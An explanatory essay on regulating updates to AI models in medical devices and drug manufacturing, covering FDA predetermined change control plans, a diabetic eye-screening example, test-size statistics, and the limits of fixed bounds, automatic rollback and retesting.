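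Under US device law, a manufacturer can update a model without a new application each time by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan contains the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

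The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). If the FDA authorises a manufacturer's plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain. Some other modifications still require a new application. For the riskiest devices, the change must be consistent with the plan and the device must remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

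A company that sells software for finding diabetic eye disease might want to retrain its model every year and add two handheld cameras. Its plan would name the cameras, describe where the new photographs will come from, and commit the company to testing each version on new patients. A version would have to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear at least 85% of those without it. If it missed either threshold, the old version would stay in use. A third camera, or a feature that detects glaucoma, would be outside the plan.

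| Question | Who answers it without a plan | Who answers it with a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Is this kind of change acceptable? | FDA reviewers, for each change that needs an application | FDA reviewers, once, before the first sale |
| Are the tests and pass marks good enough? | FDA reviewers, for each such change | FDA reviewers, once, before the first sale |
| Did the new version pass? | The company, then FDA reviewers | The company |
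| Is this patient's result right? | Whoever checked it before | The same people |

The plan therefore moves the regulator's check from each update to the original approval. The company still runs its own test, and a doctor still sees the same number of patients' results. The FDA's 2023 draft covered modifications that software implements automatically as well as those that people make, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. If software both made the changes and judged the test results, a new version could reach patients before anyone had looked at it.

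The FDA's reviewers won't see the later results, so they need to examine the size of the planned tests closely. IDx-DR's original trial included 198 people with more than mild disease. In a test of that size, a new version with a true detection rate of only 84% would have about a one-in-three chance of scoring 85% or better. If the company tried three such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 70%. The plan should require a larger test or a higher pass mark, and limit the number of attempts.

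The company also has to track which version each clinic uses. The FDA added a section on version control when it first finalised the guidance in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024).

Experience with these plans is limited. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter in which Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI devices weren't using the plans, and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

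European medicines law has a related tool, the change management protocol, in which a company agrees with the regulator beforehand how it will make and test a future change to an approved product. EMA's Brendan Cuddy told O'Connell that the revised rules on such changes provide a legal basis for these protocols. The draft Annex 22 has no equivalent for AI models. Adding one would let manufacturers update models faster while keeping a person's judgement in the process, though most of that judgement would come before the update.

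### Limits, rollback and retesting

Supporters of self-correcting systems can combine three safeguards: fixed limits on what the system does, an automatic return to the old model if the new one performs badly, and a test of each version before release.

**Fixed outer limits** work best for a system that adjusts a process. Whatever the syringe model learns, it can't set the machine outside the validated ranges. But settings that are each acceptable may be harmful together, so a company has to know which combinations are safe as well as the safe range for each setting. Ten settings have 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of highest and lowest values alone.

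Limits are much less useful for a system that classifies things. If a model rates deviations as low, medium or high, all three ratings are permitted, so no outer limit would stop it from gradually rating more of the serious ones as low.

Automatic rollback depends on noticing that the new model is worse. Imagine a line that fills 200,000 vials a day, of which 100 are defective. The old model misses two of the defective vials each day, and the updated model misses four. If inspectors recheck 1% of the accepted vials, they will find a missed defect about once every 25 days instead of once every 50. It would take months to be confident that the rate had doubled. Rollback would then restore the old model, but hospitals would already have used some of the vials.

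The old model may no longer be suitable either. If the system had adapted to a new supplier's glass, the old model would not have been trained on that glass. The factory would then need inspectors or a separate machine until engineers had tested a replacement.

**Retesting before release** comes closest to answering the objection, because it turns a learning system into a series of static ones. Testers must compare each update with the originally approved version as well as the latest one. If each update may miss up to 0.1 percentage points more defects than the last, a model that initially missed 2% of defects could miss 4% after 20 updates, even though every update passed its test.

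The test also has to cover the controls around the model. A confidence threshold of 0.9 may hold back most errors in one version and few in the next, because retraining can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. A company would have to choose the threshold again after each update, but would not have to adjust a scale that weighs the vials.

Reusing one set of test cases saves work, but the models gradually come to fit it, and the set goes out of date for the same reason the model does. A company that retrains its model for new glass needs test vials made of that glass, and the inspectors who no longer check the line's output would have to spend some of their time deciding which vials are defective.
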